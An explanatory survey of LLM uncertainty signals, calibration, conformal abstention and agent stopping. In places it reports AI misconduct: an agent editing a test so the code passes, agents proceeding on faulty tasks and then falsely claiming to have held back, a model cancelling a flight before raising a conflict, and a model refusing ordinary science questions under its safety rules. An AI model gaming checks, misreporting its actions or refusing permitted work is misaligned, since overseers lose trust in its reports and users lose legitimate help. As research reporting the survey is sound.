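The easiest signal to compute is the probability of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Long answers have low products even when they are good, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This average can still be low because the model is uncertain about the wording rather than the answer. For example, a model may always name Paris as the capital of France, yet split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence.

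A related signal is P(True). The overseer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score.

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "likely". This works with any service, but the model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so the number need not match the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer.

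Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared each answer with eight new ones and called the model confident only if all eight matched it.

A probe scores an answer using the model's internal activity. For every token, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers collect these lists for many answers already marked right or wrong, and fit a weight to each position so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. They can then calculate the same sum for a new answer and convert it into a score between 0 and 1. Wang took the numbers from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over the whole answer. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals, which for Claude or GPT only the provider has.

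### Semantic entropy by hand

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D.

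1. The model answers the question ten times, choosing its tokens partly at random.
2. A language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. The overseer calculates the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ p ln p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The standard version weights each answer by its probability, but this simpler version performs about as well and needs only the text.

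Suppose that seven answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names another protein.

| Meaning | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| G12C | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| G12D | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Another protein | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats (natural-log units). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten answers of G12C would give 0, and so would ten answers of G12D, so the score cannot distinguish a model that is always right from one that makes the same mistake every time.

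Sorting answers by meaning can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster had launched its digital service, and some answers gave the exact date while others gave only the year. The method put them in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

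The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

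A model can do badly on one measure and fairly well on the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found this with unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. The model had to put its chance of settling each one at 50% or more, and to state that chance as a number. After they excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated, the model worked on the remaining 87 and solved nine.

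| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The gap in the lowest band is 47.7 percentage points, and the weighted average of all five gaps gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found only nine. Its ranking of the conjectures still had some value, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were so few solutions, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.91.

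Conversely, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average but does not help a reader decide which answers to check.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If answers given 80% confidence have been right about 40% of the time, an overseer can read "80%" as 40%, but no adjustment can separate right and wrong answers that have the same score. The adjustment is reliable only while the system stays the same, so a silent shift can make it wrong without changing the reported scores.

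### Results on ordinary questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school arithmetic. These AUROCs are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
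| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

In another test, on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people, semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

These models are old, and they made many arbitrary mistakes. Semantic entropy does much worse when the mistakes are consistent. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. A model that has learned a misconception from its training data tends to repeat it, so its answers agree.

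Stated confidence has become quite good in some newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had a minute per question and internet access (0.105). But five models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model (82.7% of answers right), but Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better calibrated.

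Confidence expressed in words can be less informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at choosing words for how likely an outcome was, but when describing how uncertain a prediction was, it used a few moderate terms regardless of the underlying numbers. Some of that caution may be appropriate, since the scoring penalised models for avoiding extreme words. Even so, an overseer could not use those words to distinguish more certain predictions from less certain ones.

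### Why reinforcement learning can raise confidence too far

Language models begin as base models, trained only to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured such models' confidence by sampling repeated answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share that fell in the largest group. When the models answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence was well calibrated on four sets of questions, although nobody had trained them to be calibrated.

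Base models may be calibrated because training corrects probabilities that are too high or too low. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should make that correction. But the model can make it only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is feasible when the question asks for a capital city, but much harder when the answer depends on a page of reasoning. As this explanation predicts, calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step. It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

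In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts problems, a program marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but not enough to justify the extra confidence. A version of the ECE that counts only the confidence bands where the model is overconfident rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

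Ma and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which counts only whether the final answer is right. Training therefore favors concentrating probability on one successful answer over keeping some on alternatives. An overseer who tracked average confidence from version to version would have seen uncertainty fall while overconfidence grew.

Training can also reduce the problem. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer, then rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. This reduced the average ECE across five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) preserved accuracy and calibration in two small mathematics models by changing the training objective. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating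 Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first taught models to use a wide range of confidence levels, because reinforcement learning has little variation to learn from when models state nearly the same confidence every time. The method improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

### Confident errors

A model can be confidently wrong even about something it normally gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025) selected trivia and search questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They asked the same questions again after a harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty score above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The result held whether certainty was measured by token probability, the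 gap between the two most likely tokens, or semantic entropy.

Instruction tuning made high-probability errors more common. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9. A model with 27 billion weights did no better than one with 9 billion.

The same confident errors recurred more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introduction, a dialogue between two students, and compared the results. For Llama on trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, against less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The introduction worked like an uncommanded mode change in that it changed the answer to the same question, and in a substantial minority of cases the certainty score stayed high.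 *HACK* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, found that some methods for reducing false answers work well on average but fail disproportionately on confident errors.

Probes catch some of these errors. The final version of Simhi and colleagues' paper includes a probe-based method that did better on them than existing methods. Wang measured the advantage on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which asks for calculations from company filings. When all eight repetitions gave the same answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Among these unanimous answers, probes separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best of the token probabilities and P(True).

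The probe's advantage was greatest when a model had read the correct numbers from the filing but applied the wrong operation or got the sign wrong. A reviewer who checked only the 20% of answers the probe rated worst would find 45% of Qwen3-8B's errors, compared with 37% using P(True) and 20% by choosing at random.

Part of a probe's score may come from superficial features of the text. Wang trained a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which could not have understood the questions, and the probe still scored about 0.63. The gain from reading a trained model's activity is therefore smaller than a comparison with chance (0.5) would suggest.

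Some probes predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) showed that these probes can replace most of the repeated sampling, although methods that used about ten times as much compute remained more accurate. Such a probe is also likely to miss an error that the model makes every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero.

### Degradation and lost context

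An uncertainty score depends on what is in the model's context. Suppose a programmer tells an agent that a program stores prices in cents, and a fault in the harness later removes that message from the context. The programmer then asks for a five-dollar fee, and the agent writes code that adds 5 instead of 500. If nothing left in the context mentions cents, the model may assign the tokens in that code a high probability, write the same code in ten attempts out of ten and report a confidence of 95%. That confidence may be justified given the remaining context, because adding 5 would be right in most programs that don't mention cents.

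A model that computes its uncertainty from a shortened context cannot account for the missing text unless the remaining text indicates that something is missing, as a message like "use the unit we agreed on" might. The position-fix alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness.

None of these experiments removed part of a model's context and compared its uncertainty before and after. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) came closest, but it replaced context instead of removing it. The researchers wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, put a wrong result into an earlier step of some copies, and had small models continue from there. Probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91.

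Almost none of this information appeared in the text. The best token-based signal for each model scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Four standard models never hedged in 258 answers each, and a model that reasoned at length before answering hedged in 1% to 2% of its answers. When the researchers required a confidence score, the models' scores collapsed to two values, and answers with either score were wrong about equally often.

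An overseer could have used the probes to detect that something was wrong with the context, but not to predict whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). The second result is less certain than the first, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so few answers could go from right to wrong. Deleted context may also be harder to detect than corrupted context, because a wrong sum conflicts with the numbers beside it, while a deletion can leave consistent text.

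Other kinds of degradation have been tested only indirectly. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 scored worse at low reasoning effort (0.141) than at standard (0.117) or high (0.121). The worse score could come from more errors, less accurate confidence or both, so it does not show whether stated confidence fell along with accuracy.

The same benchmark suggests a risk when a router changes the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave confidence scores of about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was often wrong when its score was high. A user who had learned to trust "90%" from Gemini 3.1 Pro would be misled if Flash-Lite began to answer instead. A score's meaning depends on which model produced it, but software can compute one for every answer, even when no overseer suspects a change.

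Token probabilities might expose some faults in the service itself. In August 2025, a sampling fault in Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token, so the service must have chosen a less likely one. A log of the model's probabilities should then have shown more unlikely choices than usual. The log would have had to record the probabilities before the faulty step, because that step removed the most likely token from the options.

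An overseer could also track average uncertainty over time without marking any answers, but a small decline in accuracy would be hard to detect this way. On the misconception questions in *The Confidence Manifold*, average semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with wide variation in both groups. If accuracy fell from 80% to 77% and nothing else changed, the overall average would rise by 0.03 × 0.055, or less than 0.002. Detecting that rise would take about 60,000 questions in each period, compared with about 2,900 if someone marked the answers. A fault that raised uncertainty on every question would be much easier to detect, as would a decline on questions where semantic entropy better separates right answers from wrong ones.

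### Strategy changes

Uncertainty scores estimate whether an answer is correct, but a system can answer correctly while doing the wrong task. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent instead edits the test so that the program passes. The agent may then say, correctly and with high confidence, that the program will pass. Its confidence might be higher than if it had tried to fix the program, because editing the test is easier.

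Repeated runs help only if the strategy varies between them. If the agent edits the test in all ten runs, the semantic entropy is zero. If it edits the test in five and repairs the program in five, the entropy may still be zero, because the final reports can all mean the same thing. Grouping the runs by the agent's actions would reveal that mixture, but not a change that affected every run.

Farquhar and colleagues' method excludes cases where a model systematically misleads its users or gives false answers in pursuit of a reward. They treat such cases as a separate problem from confabulation, even though the outputs may look alike. None of these experiments altered a model's strategy and checked whether its uncertainty changed.

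### Tasks outside the competence envelope

*ConfidenceBench* tested models more directly on unfamiliar, unanswerable questions. It included 50 that a model could not answer without having seen a particular object or event, such as what colour a kiosk on a Madrid street corner was on a given day. Strong models usually stated 25% confidence on these questions, which is the right value for a blind guess among four options. They were slightly underconfident, since they guessed correctly more often than that.

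The unsolved conjectures produced the opposite result. It is hard to tell at a glance that the model will fail on a conjecture, and a partial solution can look nearly complete. The model rated one problem at 90% because it could reduce the problem to a set of inequalities, but it could not prove them. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model's high confidence repeatedly came from mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof. Their result covers only problems that the model had rated at 50% or higher, so it does not show how well the model recognises problems it considers hopeless.

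Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why confidence may stay high on unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning makes a model extremely confident on its training problems. A small change to one of these problems can make the old answer wrong but changes the model's probabilities only slightly, so the model may still give the old answer with nearly the same confidence.

When a model invents a function name for a new programming library, semantic entropy may or may not rise. It will rise if several names look plausible, because repeated answers will differ. But if the library's naming pattern strongly suggests one name, every answer may contain it, and the entropy will then be zero whether or not the function exists.

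Probes, which do best on confident errors, tend to lose accuracy on new kinds of task. The AUROC of Wang's probes fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when they were moved between FinQA and TAT-QA, another set of questions about company reports. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, but not consistently to other fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues' trained classifier also did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on. Before a probe can be retrained for a new task, someone has to grade a set of answers, which is hardest when the task is also new to the overseer.

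## Can a language model be made to abstain when it is likely to be wrong?

The simplest way to use an uncertainty score is selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains by saying "I don't know", asking a question or handing the task to a person. Abstention works well when the overseer is inattentive, because it replaces the answer the user is waiting for and so is harder to miss than a confidence score printed beside the answer. It also appears whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

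### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold.

Khaitan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 unsolved conjectures. Because the model had stated its chance of solving each one, the conjectures supply three points on such a curve.

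| Threshold | Attempted | Coverage | Solved | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87 | 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 75% | 17 | 20% | 4 | 76% |
| 80% | 9 | 10% | 3 | 67% |

A threshold of 75% would have avoided 65 failed attempts but lost five of the nine solutions.

The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct answers from errors. If right and wrong answers get the same scores, the curve is flat, and abstaining reduces the number of answers without making the rest more reliable.

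### The price of a wrong answer

The best threshold depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

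For t = 0.75, the loss is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the system should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the system should abstain. If a mistake loses *L* points, the confidence threshold is L/(1 + L), which is 90% for a loss of 9 points.

The rule depends on knowing the true probability that an answer is right. If answers given at "80%" confidence are right only 40% of the time, each one loses 1.4 points on average.

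### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models take off no points for a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is why models continue to produce hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so they end up selecting models that guess.

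"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the errors to pretraining. A base model learns facts that follow a pattern or recur in its training text, but it cannot infer an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, but scoring models on accuracy discourages this.

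Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
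| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed about four wrong answers for every right answer it lost with GPT-5, and about two with Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model how much credit it will get for abstaining. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty for mistakes rose, and the check improved every model's score at every penalty. But without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

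Those negative scores weaken the claim that incentives are the main problem, since the models still guessed too often when the instructions stated the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues could reply that training under the old scoring had already taught the models to guess. Their experiment cannot settle this, because it changed the instructions but not the training. It also does not show that developers would build different models if leaderboards changed.

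Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that responds to a stated penalty for errors may still guess in ordinary use. Grading each response as right, wrong or an abstention also doesn't account for hedged answers, and it gives a small slip the same mark as a dangerous error.

Another objection is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. This doesn't cover mistakes that a model makes consistently, which pass a check for agreement. Even with the check, GPT-5 answered 14% of the questions incorrectly.

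### Training for calibration and abstention

Developers can also change the reward in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* with each answer and rewarded it with

c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

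If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that maximum is *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would not ensure this, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

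Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets of questions on trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. ECE is expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

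| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward reduced accuracy very little and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On the other sets the error was seven times as large, though still about half that of the other two models. Discrimination fell much less, from an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA to 0.68 elsewhere. An overseer could therefore keep using the model's ranking of its answers on a new task, but would need some marked answers from that task to set the threshold.

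A more direct method gives the model some credit in training for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the credit sets the balance between wrong answers and refusals. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learned to abstain with one fixed phrase, which software can detect by exact match. A harness could stop a task or call a person when it detects such a phrase, whereas it would first have to interpret a vague hedge.

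A model's willingness to abstain can change silently. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. If an update made a model abstain less often, users would see more complete answers and might take that for an improvement.

### Conformal abstention

A threshold on stated confidence gives no guarantee if the confidence is poorly calibrated. Conformal abstention sets the threshold using labeled examples, and its guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence scores are. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*.

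1. The overseer collects questions with known answers, say 999 of them, from the same source as the questions the system will face in use.
2. The system answers them all and gives each answer a confidence score. The overseer marks the answers right or wrong.
3. The overseer chooses the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers, α, say 5%.
4. For each possible threshold, the overseer counts the wrong answers that score at or above it. The overseer then picks the lowest threshold at which

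   (wrong answers + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ α

With α at 5%, this allows up to 49 wrong answers. From then on, the system answers only when its score reaches the threshold.

The chance that the next question receives a wrong answer is then at most 5%. If that question comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 questions in the combined set. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the system gets it wrong, so at most 50 of the 1,000 questions receive wrong answers, and the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 50 in 1,000.

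The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. If the system answers half the questions, a 5% error rate overall means that 10% of its answers are wrong. The rate is also an average, so it could be 1% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. A system that declines every question meets the guarantee too, so the error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers.

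In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' tests, the method kept errors within the chosen limit. On a question set with long answers, it declined to answer much less often than methods based on token probabilities. It did about as well as those methods on short trivia answers.

### When the system or its task has shifted

The proof holds only if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration examples. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) states explicitly that these examples must come from the true distribution of questions and answers, a condition that a silent shift breaks.

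Suppose a system answers 800 of every 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong. A fault in the harness then starts dropping part of the context, so that 200 of the 800 answers are wrong, but their scores stay the same. The system now answers 20% of all questions incorrectly, four times the 5% limit. Because the scores come from the same damaged context as the answers, coverage stays the same, and the overseer has no sign that the guarantee no longer holds.

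A shift that does lower the scores is easier to catch, because the system starts abstaining more often. Detecting a rise in abstentions from 20% to 23% takes as many questions as detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, but nobody has to mark the answers. The overseer would still have to find out whether the system had got worse or the questions had got harder.

Statisticians have several ways to repair the guarantee, and each needs its own assumption.

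- **Recalibrating regularly.** The overseer marks a new batch of examples every week, say, and resets the threshold. This assumes that the system stays the same between batches. It also takes at least 19 marked examples before a 5% limit allows the system to answer anything, and with only 19 the threshold has to exclude every wrong answer among them.
- **Reweighting the old examples.** If users start asking more legal questions, the legal examples in the calibration set can count for more. This assumes that the set contains enough of them, and that a given score on a legal question still means what it did before. It can handle a new mix of tasks, but not a model that has got worse.
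- **Adjusting the threshold after each question.** With a 5% limit, the system might raise its threshold by 0.95 of a small step after every wrong answer and lower it by 0.05 of a step otherwise. The two movements balance when 5% of questions receive wrong answers. This makes no assumption about where the questions come from, but someone has to report the errors promptly.

The last repair is the most promising after an unannounced change, but fluent errors can undermine it because the system counts any wrong answer that nobody notices as a success and lowers its threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which conditions may change in any way and the system gets feedback only on the choice it made. That feedback must still be accurate.

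### Questions with no answer

A system should also abstain when the question itself is faulty, however capable the model is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. In one, the model must work out how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. The sets also include answerable questions, to test whether models abstain too often.

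Abstention results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions about unknowable facts to near zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. When they let one of the models reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and declined on another.

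Some of these problems resemble a harness fault, because the researchers made them by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Their visible reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in the answer. An overseer who read the reasoning would therefore catch more of these cases but also get more false alarms, because some models express doubt about questions they can answer.

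A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both kinds of model. This suggests that part of the failure is habit, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying reasoning.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because another language model decided which responses counted as abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The grading prompt, which *AbstentionOPSD* reproduces, also includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, and this could bias the grading. The tested models are also old, with GPT-4o and o1 among the strongest.

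### The models of late 2026

Newer models are much better at declining factual questions they cannot answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, scored as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

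The published scores imply very different habits in two of the leading models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a mistake loses less than about half the points a right answer earns. If each mistake loses 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score roughly 44 and Fable 5.1 only 2. A user who switched between them without adjusting their habits would check too little after moving to Fable 5.1, or give up on too many questions after moving to Gemini.

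A model that rarely gives wrong answers is not necessarily useful. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In an earlier version of the ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

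Models can also refuse for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, whose safety rules made it refuse many graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. An overseer who sees a refusal needs to know whether the model lacks the knowledge, lacks a necessary fact or is following a policy, since each calls for a different response.

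### Stopping partway through a task

An agent must decide at every step whether to act or abstain, and it can be confident at each step even when the whole task is too likely to fail. If a task takes 30 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only 74% of the time. An agent with a 75% threshold should decline this task, even though every step on its own is well above the threshold.

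Stopping also does more harm once the agent has acted. Suppose that success earns 1 point, failure loses 3, and abandoning the task halfway loses 1 because the agent has already cancelled the customer's flight. Continuing is now better than stopping if the chance of success is above 50%, whereas the threshold at the start was 75%. The best time to abstain is therefore before the first action that the agent can't undo.

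*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed only in one detail that made it wrong to proceed with one of them, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent passed only if it completed the sound task and explicitly declined or queried the faulty one. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

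The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the faulty ones. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). They were not noticeably more careful with actions that changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than with requests for information.

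| What the agent did on a faulty task | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Held back without clearly saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The rarest outcome is the worst for an overseer who reads only the final message. It was more common in some models, including GPT-5.1, which did this in about one in ten of the faulty tasks that involved an action. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

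Liu and colleagues did not also test the models on single questions, so their results cannot show how much of the skill carries over from questions to tasks. The results suggest that noticing the problem is only part of the difficulty. Where the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence. Models that had completed the sound version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the faulty version. The tasks were synthetic and each model attempted them once, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between acting and abstaining appeared in every model except Opus 4.7.

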